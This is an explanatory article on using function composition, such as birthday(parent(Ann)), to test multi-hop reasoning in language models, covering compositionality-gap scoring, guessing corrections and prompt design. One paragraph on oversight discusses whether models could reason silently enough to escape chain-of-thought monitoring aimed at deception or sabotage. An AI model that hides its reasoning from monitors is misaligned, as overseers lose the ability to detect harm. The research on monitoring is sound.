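# Function composition as a test of multi-hop reasoning in language models

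## What the test asks of a model

Function composition means feeding the result of one function into another. Researchers use it to test multi-hop reasoning in language models, which means answering a question that takes more than one fact. They treat a relation as a function, a rule that takes one thing and returns one other. "Parent of" takes a person and returns a person, and "birthday of" takes a person and returns a date. The question "When is Ann's parent's birthday?" then has the form g(f(x)), where x is Ann, f is "parent of" and g is "birthday of". A model can get this question wrong even though it correctly answers who Ann's parent is and when that parent's birthday falls.

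Suppose Ann's parent is Bruno, and Bruno's birthday is 3 May. The question "When is Ann's parent's birthday?" can be written in function notation as birthday(parent(Ann)). Working from the inside out gives parent(Ann) = Bruno, then birthday(Bruno) = 3 May. Each fact looked up is a hop, so this is a two-hop question. Bruno is the bridge entity, the intermediate answer needed to answer the question but not named in it.

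| What the model does | As functions | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Follows both hops | birthday(parent(Ann)) | 3 May |
| Skips the first hop | birthday(Ann) | 14 July |
| Stops after the first hop | parent(Ann) | Bruno |
| Follows the other family's chain | birthday(parent(Cleo)) | 9 October |

Cleo's family is included so that each mistake produces a different answer. One wrong date still proves little, because a model guessing among the three dates would choose 9 October a third of the time and 3 May a third of the time. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes such a case. Given several "father of" chains and a question about a grandchild, a model assigned probabilities of 0.33, 0.32 and 0.31 to the three candidates. The first happened to be correct, so a grader who looked only at the top answer would have recorded a pass.

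Real-world relations are not always functions. Most people have two parents, for example, and a question with two right answers is hard to grade. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) handled this in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* by keeping only facts whose answer is the sole or best-known one. The order of the functions can also matter. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) include arithmetic among the 18 tasks in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* Adding 10 to 699 and then doubling gives 1418, whereas doubling first gives 1408. For some pairs, both orders give the same answer. Finding a word's opposite and then translating it into Spanish gives the same word as translating first, though the intermediate answer is different. Parent and birthday can be composed in only one order because a date has no parent, so Bruno is the only possible bridge.

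### One pass through the layers

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It chooses each new token by running a forward pass, in which it converts the text so far into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer transforms the previous layer's output, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The model adds the chosen token to the text and runs another pass. The number of layers is fixed (32 in Llama 3 8B, a common research model), which limits how many sequential steps the model can carry out in one pass.

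Under latent composition, the model answers "3 May" without writing anything first. With chain of thought, it first writes that Ann's parent is Bruno and that Bruno's birthday is 3 May. Once "Bruno" is in the text, it becomes input to later passes, and only a one-hop question remains. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) similarly describes written steps as a way to carry intermediate results through the output instead of holding them all in the activations of a single pass.

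Without the written step, both lookups have to happen inside one pass and in the right order. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, spell out why this is a real constraint. Suppose the network stores "Ann's parent is Bruno" around layer 20 and "Bruno's birthday is 3 May" around layer 10. By the time the pass has produced Bruno, it has already gone by the layers that could have turned Bruno into a date. Such a model would answer each single question perfectly and fail the composed one, with no gap in its knowledge. (Networks may store a fact in more than one place, so the picture is a simplification.)

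"3 May" is more than one token, so even an immediate answer takes more than one forward pass. The latent condition allows this and rules out only reasoning before the answer. Balesni and colleagues avoided the issue by choosing people and cities whose names are single tokens. A model told to give only the answer may still write out its reasoning first. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) found that nothing prevented this in 16 of 20 published comparisons.

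### Where the facts come from

Nobody has written about this Ann and this Bruno, so a model can answer only if someone supplies the facts. The simplest way is to state them in the prompt, the text given to the model along with the question. The facts can also be stored in the weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. Yang and colleagues illustrate the difference with the song "Superstition". A prompt can state that its singer is Stevie Wonder and that his mother is Lula, then ask who the singer's mother is. Or it can ask the question without stating either fact, so the model has to recall both.

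Composition questions test different abilities depending on whether the facts are in the prompt or in the model's weights. If the facts are in the prompt, the model must find the relevant links in the text and follow them. If they are in the weights, it must recall two facts, the second about a person the question does not name. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) asked questions about fictional people without any accompanying text. Accuracy on the single facts was zero, so there was nothing to compose. To put invented facts in the weights, researchers must train the model on them, as Balesni and colleagues did with fictional married couples.

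The stage of training at which a model is tested also matters. Pretraining, the long first stage, teaches a network to predict the next token across a huge body of text, producing a base model. Later training teaches it to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested base models so that differences between network designs would not be confused with differences in later training. The prompt gave people's birth years, included statements, for example that Bob was born in the same year as Ann, and ended with an unfinished sentence about Bob's birth year for the model to complete.

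Historical dates are a cleaner subject, but models may not recall them reliably when the facts must come from their weights. Yu and colleagues asked three base models, each with seven or eight billion weights, single questions about such dates in different wordings. The models answered correctly in every wording less than 15% of the time. That left hardly any multi-hop questions on which a wrong answer could show that a model had failed to combine facts rather than to recall them.

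### Why researchers use so small a test

When a model misses an ordinary hard question, the cause is rarely obvious. Yu and colleagues give the example of asking which came first, the telephone or flight. A model that gets this wrong may not know the dates, or may know both and fail to compare them. The first problem calls for more facts, and the second for better combining of facts. In the Ann and Bruno example, the tester knows the right answer and both steps in advance, and can ask "Who is Ann's parent?" and "When is Bruno's birthday?" separately. A model that misses either question lacks a fact. If it answers both correctly but misses the composed question, the problem is probably in combining the facts.

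A test set in a small world can also measure whether a model understands a question separately from whether it can answer it. *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* (Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno, 2026) used a world of six people and four relations (friend, enemy, parent, child). For phrases such as "Amber's parent's friend", it asked either for the formula, friend(parent(amber)), or for the person the phrase refers to. Across five language models, accuracy was 95.0% on formulas and 79.8% on people. Human volunteers did better on people (82.8%) than on formulas (71.1%), but they saw only two-relation phrases, while the models also saw phrases with up to five relations.

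A model can often parse the nested question correctly and then fail to follow the facts to the answer. I would not infer much more than that from the gap. In the plain-English version, writing the formula only requires rearranging words already in the question, without looking anything up.

### What the test is for

One reason to run the test is to learn how a model organises the facts it stores. If it can compose, it needs to store who Stevie Wonder's mother is only once, and can reach that fact from any description of him, such as the singer of a particular song or the winner of a particular prize. Otherwise, it has to store the fact again under each description. Ten relations that chain freely make a hundred ordered pairs, so the duplication grows quickly. Yang and colleagues make this argument, and add that finding no composition at all would point to a limit in the network design or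 its training.

The evidence so far indicates that a model can store both facts and still fail to compose them. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network from scratch on invented facts of the form A→B and B→C, together with some composed examples, and then tested it on new cases of A→C. The network succeeded when the B→C fact had already been the second step of a composed training example. It failed when that fact had appeared in training only on its own, even though the network could reproduce the fact.

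The test has a more practical use in model editing. Facts go out of date, and retraining a large model to correct one of them is expensive, so researchers have developed methods that change a single fact in the weights. Suppose an edit makes Dario Ann's parent. The model should then name Dario as Ann's parent and give his birthday, 9 October, as Ann's parent's birthday. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark based on this idea. In its lead example, an edit changes the British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, so the model's answer to who is married to the prime minister has to change too.

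The editing methods did badly on multi-hop questions. ROME inserts a fact by rewriting part of one layer. After ROME edited GPT-J, the model recalled 88.3% of the new facts but answered 7.4% of the multi-hop questions that depended on them. Before editing, it answered 40.5% of the multi-hop questions on the original facts. The marking was generous, since a correct answer to any one of three wordings of a question counted as a success.

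*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) named these knock-on changes "ripple effects" and found that simply stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, worked best. Later work has reduced the problem but not solved it. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026), inserting each fact redundantly instead of at a single layer raised accuracy on two-hop questions by 15.5 percentage points, roughly doubling it to about 32%. It also made the model somewhat less fluent and less accurate on unrelated facts. The gain is consistent with the view that a fact stored at the wrong depth becomes available too late in the forward pass to be used.

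The remaining use of the test is in oversight. People can read a model's chain of thought for signs of deception or sabotage, but this works only to the extent that the model has to write its reasoning down. Balesni and colleagues studied two-hop questions for this reason. If models could not combine even two facts silently, they would presumably have to write out the far longer reasoning behind a serious harm. Success on two-hop questions is much weaker evidence that models could keep such reasoning silent. A model that silently works out Bruno's birthday has shown that some unwritten reasoning is possible, but that is far from silently planning anything, and Balesni and colleagues themselves suggest that testing monitors on realistic tasks would give better evidence of whether oversight works.

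Language models have become better at combining facts without writing out the intermediate steps. Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), asked questions such as which element has the atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died (86, so radon). GPT-4, released in 2023, answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions correctly. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions correctly when its prompt included a meaningless count from 1 to 300.

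### Where the test came from

The test grew out of work on reading comprehension. *HotpotQA* (2018) collected questions that people had written about pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs, and used the term "bridge entity" for the entity linking the two. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019) found that only 27% of the HotpotQA bridge questions it examined required more than one hop. Another 35% could be answered in one hop because the surrounding paragraphs offered few plausible alternatives. For example, if a question asks for an actress with a government post and the text mentions only one, the reader can skip the film that was supposed to lead to her.

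Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, responded by generating questions from a database instead of asking people to write them. Their dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, has 192,606 questions. Its compositional questions combine one of 13 first relations, such as father, with one of 22 second relations, such as date of birth. Those two relations together give birthday(father(x)), almost exactly as in Ann's case. Each question comes with its path, stored as triples such as (John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter; father; John Cecil, 6th Earl of Exeter). Ho and colleagues also required the paragraph about the first person to mention the bridge entity but not contain the final answer.

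These conditions reduced shortcuts, which are ways to reach the right answer without using the bridge entity, but did not eliminate them. A model built to answer from single paragraphs still scored 55.9 F1 on the new set, compared with 64.6 on HotpotQA. F1 measures overlap with the right answer on a scale of 0 to 100.

The test also asks each hop as a separate question. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) did this with three systems that answered HotpotQA questions from the supplied paragraphs. One system correctly gave 1999 as the year Guns N' Roses promoted a certain Arnold Schwarzenegger film, but named the wrong film when asked which one it was. The systems missed at least one of the two sub-questions for 49.8% to 60.4% of the questions they answered correctly. Strict matching inflates these figures. If near matches are accepted, the paper's figures work out to 38% to 49%.

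Tang and colleagues looked for correct answers that models reached without the intermediate steps. In 2022, Press and colleagues looked for the opposite failure. They asked GPT-3 models two-hop questions, along with each hop separately, and gave them no paragraphs to read. They measured how often a model got both hops right but the composed question wrong, and called this share the compositionality gap.

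## Scoring composition against knowledge of the single facts

To measure the compositionality gap, a tester first asks the two single questions, about Ann's parent (x to f(x)) and about Bruno's birthday (f(x) to g(f(x))). The second question names Bruno, so the model can answer it correctly even if it got the first one wrong. If the model answers both correctly, the tester asks the composed question (x to g(f(x))). The gap is the share of these composed questions that the model gets wrong.

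Suppose a tester has 1,000 such chains and, for good measure, asks the composed question about all of them. The counts below are invented.

| | Composed answer right | Composed answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hops right | 360 | 240 | 600 |
| At least one hop wrong | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| All chains | 460 | 540 | 1,000 |

Only the top row counts toward the gap. The model knows the hops of 600 chains but fails to compose 240 of them, so the gap is 240/600, or 40%.

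Papers do not always calculate figures with the same name in the same way. *AgentCoMa* (2025), a benchmark of everyday problems that mix common sense with arithmetic, subtracts accuracy on the composed questions from accuracy on the separate steps. With the invented counts, this gives 60% minus 46%, a gap of 14 points. Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, divide the same 240 failures by all the wrong composed answers, which gives 240/540, or 44%. Readers who see "18% compositional failure" in one paper and "40% gap" in another cannot tell which model composes better without checking the denominators.

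*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests models on 20 chains, such as Eiffel Tower to France to Paris. Qwen3-1.7B answered all 40 single-hop questions correctly. It composed 12 of the 20 chains under one wording of the composed question and 14 under another, so its gap was 40% or 30%. Gemma-3-1B also knew every hop. It composed 11 chains under each wording, but only nine under both. Its gap is therefore 45% under either wording, 55% if it must succeed under both, and 35% if one success is enough. The typical mistake was to stop at the bridge and give, for example, "Denmark" as the capital of Hamlet's country.

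### The gap as models grew

Press and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022). One of their question sets, Compositional Celebrities, has questions about an attribute of the country where a celebrity was born, such as its telephone calling code. Celebrities' birthplaces and countries' calling codes are both easy to find in text, but few pages are likely to mention a particular celebrity and a calling code together. In *Distributional reasoning in LLMs* (2024), Shalev, Feder and Goldstein used 6,547 questions of 14 types from the set, whose bridge entities include 117 countries.

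The gap did not narrow in the larger GPT-3 models that Press and colleagues tested. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) cites this result as evidence that scale alone does not solve the problem. But a larger model can answer more composed questions even if the gap stays the same. If a small model knows both hops of 200 chains and composes 120 of them, while a large one knows both hops of 600 and composes 360, both have a gap of 40%.

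Khandelwal and Pavlick (ICML 2026) repeated the measurement on newer models and a wider range of functions. Nine of their 18 tasks chain two facts about the world, such as a song's artist and that artist's birth year. In the other nine, the model does arithmetic (four tasks), gives a word's opposite in another language (three), reverses a word after dropping its last letter (one), or names a colour after rotating its hue (one).

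 For their widest comparison of models they used four tasks, with 100 examples of each.

| First function | Second function | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Book to author | Author to birth year | *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* → John Boyne → 1971 |
| Park to country | Country to capital | Mount Rainier National Park → United States → Washington, D.C. |
| Word to opposite | English to Spanish | bogus → authentic → auténtico |
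| Add 100 | Double | 922 → 1022 → 2044 |

The prompt showed ten solved pairs and then a new input, without naming the relation. An answer counted only if it matched the expected one exactly. If a task allows a second route, the model had to get the hops on that route right too. For the last row, it also had to double 922 to get 1844 and then go from 1844 to 2044, so "knows all the hops" is a stricter condition there than in Ann's case.

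On the full set of 18 tasks, the gap for the three-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 ranged from 20% to 100%. The correlation between how many hops it knew on a task and how well it composed them was zero. The gaps for each model on the four tasks were as follows.

| Models compared | Gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 billion to 405 billion weights | 72% → 39% |
| OLMo 2, from 1 billion to 32 billion weights | 74% → 49% |
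| GPT-4o → o4-mini | 49% → 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 41% → 31% |

Increasing model size helped less and less, and the gap was the same for the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. The last two rows show o4-mini and R1, reasoning models that could write up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning before answering, so those rows mostly compare written with unwritten composition. The o4-mini result is hard to attribute to any one cause because OpenAI has not published how the model works.

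The DeepSeek difference is the least certain of the four. If a model knows all the hops for half of the 400 questions, its gap is calculated from 200 cases, and a figure near 40% has a sampling error of about seven percentage points either way. A fall from 41% to 31% is close to that range, while a fall from 49% to 18% is far outside it.

### What a perfect composer would score

A model that always combines two facts correctly can still show a composition gap if its recall is unreliable. Suppose it recalls each fact 90% of the time, independently on each question, and has answered both single-hop questions correctly. The composed question requires it to recall both facts again, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the tester would measure a gap of 19%.

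The size of this error depends on how the unreliability is spread across facts. Suppose instead that the model always recalls 80% of the facts and recalls the other 20% half the time. Average accuracy is still 90%, but requiring one correct answer to the single-hop question now filters out many of the unreliable facts. A fact that passes is recalled again with probability 0.85/0.9, about 94%, so a model that composes perfectly scores 89%.

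Yu and colleagues measured the problem on real models by asking for each date in four wordings. The most stable model they tested, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had a stability score of 89.9%, so both facts would be stable in about 81% of pairs. They counted a fact as known only if the model got it right in all four wordings. Between 15% and 44% of the questions that passed the usual single check failed this stricter one. Checking each hop only once overstated composition failure by 2.5 to 9.8 points, depending on the model.

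The stricter filter still left real differences between models. Three models with nearly the same stability (87.7%, 88.0% and 89.9%) were asked which of two events came first, a question that compares two facts instead of chaining them. They got 0 of 17, 9 of 19 and 3 of 25 wrong. Because the filter leaves so few questions, these error rates are imprecise. Nine failures in 19 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 25% to 70%.

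Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) avoid filtering in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*. They joined 1,200 pairs of school maths problems so that the answer to the first became a number in the second. If a model solves the first set with accuracy S1 and the second with accuracy S2, they expect it to score S1 × S2 on the joined problems, and they call any shortfall the reasoning gap. A model at 90% on both sets should score 81%, so the expected score already allows for mistakes on single problems. The gap was two to twelve times as large for cheaper models as for more expensive models from the same family, even where the two did about equally well on single problems.

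Multiplying accuracies assumes that a model is as likely to get each step right inside the joined problem as alone, and that success on one step is independent of success on the other, as *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) spells out. The second assumption tends to fail for facts about people. If half the people in a test are famous and the model knows both hops for them, and the other half are obscure and it knows neither, then S1 and S2 are both 50% and their product is 25%, but a model that composes perfectly scores 50%. A model that fails on half the chains whose facts it knows would score exactly 25% and appear to have no gap. Hosseini and colleagues' own results cast doubt on the first assumption, because several models solved the first problem less often when a second one followed it in the prompt.

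Allowing repeated attempts can also create a gap between the separate and joined scores even if the model has no difficulty with composition itself. If a model solves each of two steps half the time, and the tester allows two tries per question and accepts any success, the model has a 0.75 × 0.75 = 56% chance of solving both steps when they are tested separately. It has only a 44% chance of solving the joined problem, because it must get both steps right in the same try.

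Scoring also introduces errors. Yu and colleagues re-examined 251 apparent composition failures and found that 70 were scoring or formatting problems, with the model's reasoning substantially correct. Exact matching, which Khandelwal and Pavlick used, can raise or lower the measured gap. One of their bridge entities is "Technion – Israel Institute of Technology". A model that answered "Technion" would be marked wrong on that hop, and the chain would be excluded from the count. If the long name were the final answer, the same reply would count as a failure to compose.

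### Correcting for guesses

Some right answers are luck, and the fewer the possible answers, the more luck there is. Let c be the share of questions on which the model really composes, and suppose that on the rest it picks at random among m equally likely answers. Its accuracy a is then c + (1 − c)/m. Solving for c gives

c = (a − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

In the invented test, the model composed 360 of 600 chains, so a is 60%. If every question had three possible answers, as in Allen-Zhu's test with three birth years, c would be (0.60 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33) = 40%, and the gap would grow from 40% to 60%. With nine possible answers, such as the first digit of a calling code, c would be 55%. With a hundred, c would be just under 60%, almost the same as a.

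School examiners used the idea long before anyone tested language models. *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items* traces the version for true-or-false questions to 1920, when the score was the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones. With m options, the examiner deducts 1/(m − 1) of a mark for each wrong answer. For three options, 360 right answers and 240 wrong ones give 360 − 240/2 = 240 out of 600, the same 40%. *None of the Others* (2025) applies the formula to language models under the name Cohen's kappa. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how models interpret audiovisual art, applies it to each question separately because the number of options varies.

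The usual criticism of the formula is that it assumes a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly. In composition tests, wrong answers often reflect partial knowledge. A model that answers "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country has completed the first hop but not the second. If a model always gives either the right answer or the bridge entity, it is never right by luck, and the correction lowers its score unfairly. When some answers are more common than others, the correction can be too small. If 40% of the parks in a test were American, a model that always answered "Washington, D.C." would score 40% however many capitals there are, so 0.40 would have to replace 1/m in the formula.

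### Right answers without both facts

In the invented table, the model missed a hop on 100 chains but still answered the composed question correctly. The gap excludes these chains, but they affect how to interpret the 360 successes above them.

A model can reach the right answer through a wrong bridge. If it gives France as the birthplace of a singer born in Germany, it will still answer correctly that her native country uses the euro. The model may also have seen x and the final answer together in training, or it may fill in a plausible bridge. Shalev and colleagues asked models the birthplace questions about 100 made-up people and found that the models processed them much as they did questions about real celebrities. A model that fills in a birthplace for a real person it has little information about will sometimes pick the right country.

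In other cases the model has the fact but fails the single question that asks for it. Meng and colleagues supplied two documents with each question and discarded every question that their models could answer without both. When Gemma-3-27B correctly answered English questions about English documents, it still got at least one sub-question wrong 12% of the time. For Chinese questions with a document in another language, it missed the first sub-question alone in 33% of the cases it got right. Deleting words from the input showed that the first document still accounted for at least a third of the two documents' influence on the answer, so the model was using a document that it could not answer a direct question about.

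In the bottom row of the table, the model got 100 of 400 chains right, or 25%, without showing that it knew both hops. If routes other than composition give the right answer at the same rate in the top row, replacing 1/m with 0.25 gives c = (0.60 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 47%, and a gap of 53% instead of 40%. The 25% is a rough estimate for the top row. It could be too low, because shortcuts are probably more common for the well-known people there, or too high, because the model may have known both hops in some of the 100 chains.

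### Which facts get into the test

Khandelwal and Pavlick chose well-known subjects, judging fame by the number of links to an item in the database Wikidata or votes for a film on IMDb. They kept only subjects with a single right answer, and left out parks and landmarks in their country's capital. If asked for the capital of the country where a Paris landmark stands, a model could answer with the landmark's city without identifying the country as France.

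Choosing famous subjects probably makes the gap smaller. Models recall facts about famous subjects more consistently, so fewer chains fail because the model fails to recall one of the facts. Famous subjects are also more likely to have appeared next to the final answer in training. A gap measured on celebrities may be a poor guide to how a model handles people it has read about only a few times.

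Scoring a model only on chains whose hops it knows means that different models are scored on different chains. The small model from earlier knows 200 famous chains and composes 120 of them, a gap of 40%. Suppose the larger model composes 160 of those 200, a gap of 20%, and also knows 400 obscure chains, of which it composes 200, a gap of 50%. Its overall gap is 240/600, also 40%, even though it composes more of the chains that both models know.

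Comparing models on the same chains removes this effect. Yu and colleagues built 360 short questions from the 113 facts on which three models were all reliable. Qwen2.5-7B failed 10.8% of the questions, Mistral-7B 16.7% and Qwen3-8B none. The test is easy, however, because it uses only facts that the weakest of the three models also knew. On a mixed set of science and history questions, Qwen3-8B failed 21 of the 100 questions whose facts it knew.

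## How the prompt is worded to isolate composition

A model can get the composed question wrong because of its wording. It may misparse the nested relations in "Ann's parent's birthday", or misidentify the task demonstrated by a set of solved examples. Wording can also make the test too easy if it lets the model write Bruno's name before it answers.

Researchers put the composed question to a model in four main forms.

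| Form | Ann's question | What the wording supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Nested phrase | When is Ann's parent's birthday? | Both relations |
| Sentence to complete | The birthday of Ann's parent is | Both relations, and a place where only the answer fits |
| Bracketed sub-question | What is the birthday of (Ann's parent)? | Both relations, and which one to work out first |
| Bare pair, after solved pairs | Q: Ann A: | Only the starting point |

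A person would ask using the nested phrase, which English allows in two orders. "Ann's parent's birthday" starts from Ann and names the relations in the order a reader would follow them, while "the birthday of the parent of Ann" names them in reverse. The order could matter for a language model because its computation at each word can use only the text up to that word. In the possessive form, the model can identify Bruno as Ann's parent by the word "parent's", before "birthday" appears. In the "of" form, it can't look up anything about Ann's family until the last word.

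Incomplete sentences suit base models, which only continue text. Yang and colleagues used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The natural continuation is a name, so the model has no obvious place to write out its reasoning before the answer.

Allen-Zhu used the same ending, "was born in the year of", for one-hop and two-hop questions. Every model got at least 99.1% of the one-hop questions right when the prompt contained no unrelated text, so the ending was not what made the two-hop questions hard. A two-hop question looks like a one-hop question, and only the same-year statements above it make a second lookup necessary. Two-hop accuracy stayed near chance when Allen-Zhu tried other question wordings, answer formats and attributes, such as cities and colleges.

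Brackets show the model which part to work out first. With brackets, the earlier question about Tesla becomes "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" A tester can insert any question with a numerical answer into any question that takes a number, without rewriting the grammar. Because brackets make the question easier to parse, a right answer is weaker evidence that the model can understand nested English.

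### Leaving the functions unnamed

Prompts made of bare input-output pairs give the model the fewest hints about the intermediate step. Khandelwal and Pavlick, for example, paired "Heartbreak Hotel" with 1935 without mentioning artists or birth years. They wanted to see whether a model computes the bridge entity without a cue, and a prompt asking for "the birth year of the artist" would push it towards the artist. Short pairs also suited their tools for reading a model's internal activity, which work best on a few tokens at a time.

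The drawback is that the model has to infer the task, and some tasks are easily mistaken for others. A prompt that pairs "Heartbreak Hotel" with 1935, the year Elvis Presley was born, looks like it is about release years, though the song came out in 1956. A model that answers with release years has misread the task but is scored as failing to compose. The dataset had 958 songs, and the three-billion-parameter Llama 3 got every hop and the composed question right on fewer than ten of them. Misreading is only a possible cause, since the model met the same standard on at least ten of the film questions, which can be misread in the same way.

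Khandelwal and Pavlick also kept the answer out of the examples. For the query 699 in the task "add 10, then double", they excluded any example that contained 699, either intermediate result (709, or 1398 if doubling comes first) or either final result (1418 or 1408). Similarly, if the query was a park in the United States, none of the ten solved pairs could involve another American park. A model that copied an answer from the examples would therefore always be wrong.

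The rule does not remove overlap within a single question. One item asks for the headquarters of the company that makes the Toyota Alphard. The company is Toyota and its headquarters are in the city of Toyota, so a model that stops after the first hop gives the right answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick excluded such overlaps when they examined the model's internals, but not when they measured accuracy.

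Changing the template for the solved pairs made no significant difference to the results of the three-billion-parameter Llama 3. This test covered only one small model on four tasks, and 100 questions per task is too few to reveal a change of two or three points.

A clear gap remained when the solved pairs were preceded by an instruction, such as "Add 100." for a single hop or "Add 100, multiply by 2." for the composed question. But the gap shrank faster as models grew, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 came much closer to closing it. This test left out the OpenAI models and the instruction-trained 405-billion-parameter Llama because their replies became harder to constrain once the prompt contained an instruction.

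Some of the gap that large models show on bare pairs therefore probably comes from working out what the task is. The instruction "Add 100, multiply by 2" may also have helped by listing the steps in the order the model should carry them out. Comparing it with an instruction that names the same operations in reverse, such as "Give twice the number that is 100 more than the input", would separate the effect of naming the operations from the effect of giving their order.

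### Catching a model that reverses the order

Because parent and birthday compose in only one order, a model could ignore word order and still pass. To check whether a model respects order, a tester needs two relations that compose in either order, such as parent and friend. Suppose Bruno's friend is Elif, and Ann's friend is Cleo, whose parent is Dario. The tester asks, "Who is Ann's parent's friend?"

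| What the model does | As functions | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the phrase | friend(parent(Ann)) | Elif |
| Reverses the order | parent(friend(Ann)) | Dario |
| Skips the first hop | friend(Ann) | Cleo |
| Stops after the first hop | parent(Ann) | Bruno |

People make these mistakes too. In *Compositional learning of functions in humans and machines* (2024), participants combined functions that changed pictures of cars, for example by attaching a window or painting the window green. Some applied only one function, and others applied both in the wrong order, which produced a green window instead of a plain one. It was not always clear which mistake a participant had made. If painting came first, there was no window to paint, so a participant who stopped after that step produced the same unchanged car as one who had copied the picture.

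Only four of Khandelwal and Pavlick's 18 tasks give a different answer when the two functions are swapped. Three are arithmetic, and the fourth drops the last letter of a word and then reverses it, which turns "responsible" into "lbisnopser". Reversing the word first gives "elbisnopse". Five other tasks give the same answer in both orders, and the nine factual tasks work in only one order.

Even with reversible relations, the two orders may lead to the same person. Evelo and colleagues illustrate their test with a simplified world of four people. Amber's friend is Christina, whose enemy is Bryan. Amber's enemy is Dana, whose friend is also Bryan. In the illustration, "Who is the enemy of the friend of Amber?" is the worked example, and the model must then find the friend of the enemy of Amber. A model would answer correctly even if it reversed the order or copied the answer from the example.

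Suppose everyone has one friend and one enemy, both ties are mutual, and nobody's friend is also their enemy. Four people then form a ring in which friendships and enmities alternate. Going to the friend and then the enemy moves two places round the ring in one direction, and going to the enemy and then the friend moves two places in the other, so both routes end at the person opposite, whoever the question starts from. Six people under the same conditions form a ring of six, where the two routes always end at different people. Evelo and colleagues used six people in the actual test.

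### Understanding the phrase and finding the person

The averages in the first section come from their test, the Personal Relation Task, on which models did better at writing formulas and humans did better at finding people. Each average combines two versions of the test that produce very different results.

One version of the prompt uses ordinary names. The other replaces the names of people and relations in the answers with arbitrary letters, so that Felicia becomes q and friend(parent(amber)) becomes x(k(h)). Evelo and colleagues added the letters partly to make it unlikely that the format had appeared in the models' training data. The letters also prevent a model from producing the formula just by rearranging the question's words.

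The paper's detailed results, averaged over its two phrase orders, separate the versions.

| What the question asks for | Humans, two relations | Models, two relations | Models, five relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, with names | 89.1% | 97.8% | 95.8% |
| Formula, with letters | 53.1% | 93.8% | 91.5% |
| Person, with names | 84.4% | 96.5% | 86.5% |
| Person, with letters | 81.3% | 84.0% | 55.8% |

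With names and two relations, the models were almost as good at finding the person as at writing the formula. The difference grew to about nine points with five relations. Most of the 15-point gap between the average scores on the two tasks comes from the version with letters, where a model has to translate between letters and people as well as follow the relations. That extra work could explain much of the drop, so the 15-point gap exaggerates how badly models follow relations once they have understood the phrase.

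The human results depend even more on the letters. With names, volunteers wrote formulas slightly more accurately than they identified people, though the small difference could be due to chance. Evelo and colleagues recruited 40 volunteers and kept the 32 who answered all four single-relation questions correctly, just as tests of language models often keep only the chains whose individual hops the model knows. Each of the 32 answered eight test questions, and every human percentage in the table is based on 64 answers.

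The choice between the possessive and "of" orders had no consistent effect on the models. For example, on phrases with three relations, Llama 3.3 scored 70% on the possessive form and 100% on the "of" form when it had to find the person by name. With letters, it scored 47.5% on the possessive form and 30% on the "of" form. Each figure comes from 40 questions.

The Personal Relation Task does not measure latent composition, because the model could write down each intermediate person. Every prompt included a similar question solved step by step and told the model to answer in the same format. Evelo and colleagues excluded the links used in that solution from the test questions so the model could not reuse them. Two of the five models were also trained to reason before answering.

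Reasoning training seems to help even when every model is allowed to write out its steps. Evelo and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. On the hardest questions, with five relations and letters, the original found the right person 25% of the time and the retrained version 77.5%. They used one prompt format and ran each model once.

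### When examples of the single steps do harm

A solved composed question in the prompt shows a model what the task is. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* that solved single-step questions usually lower accuracy on the composed task, even though they demonstrate its parts.

In one of the nine tasks, an asterisk before two words means "replace each word with its opposite", and a hash sign after them means "swap them". The model should answer "* Dry Lie" with "Wet Stand" and "Sad Less #" with "Less Sad". The composed question "* Rich Humble #" has the answer "Proud Poor". The symbols did not have these meanings in pretraining, so the model had to learn both operations, and how to combine them, from the prompt.

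Liu and colleagues tested 12 openly available models, shuffling the examples in each prompt. Adding composed examples raised accuracy, but adding single-skill examples generally lowered it. For Llama-13B, average accuracy fell by 7.5% as the number of examples per skill rose from 2 to 30.

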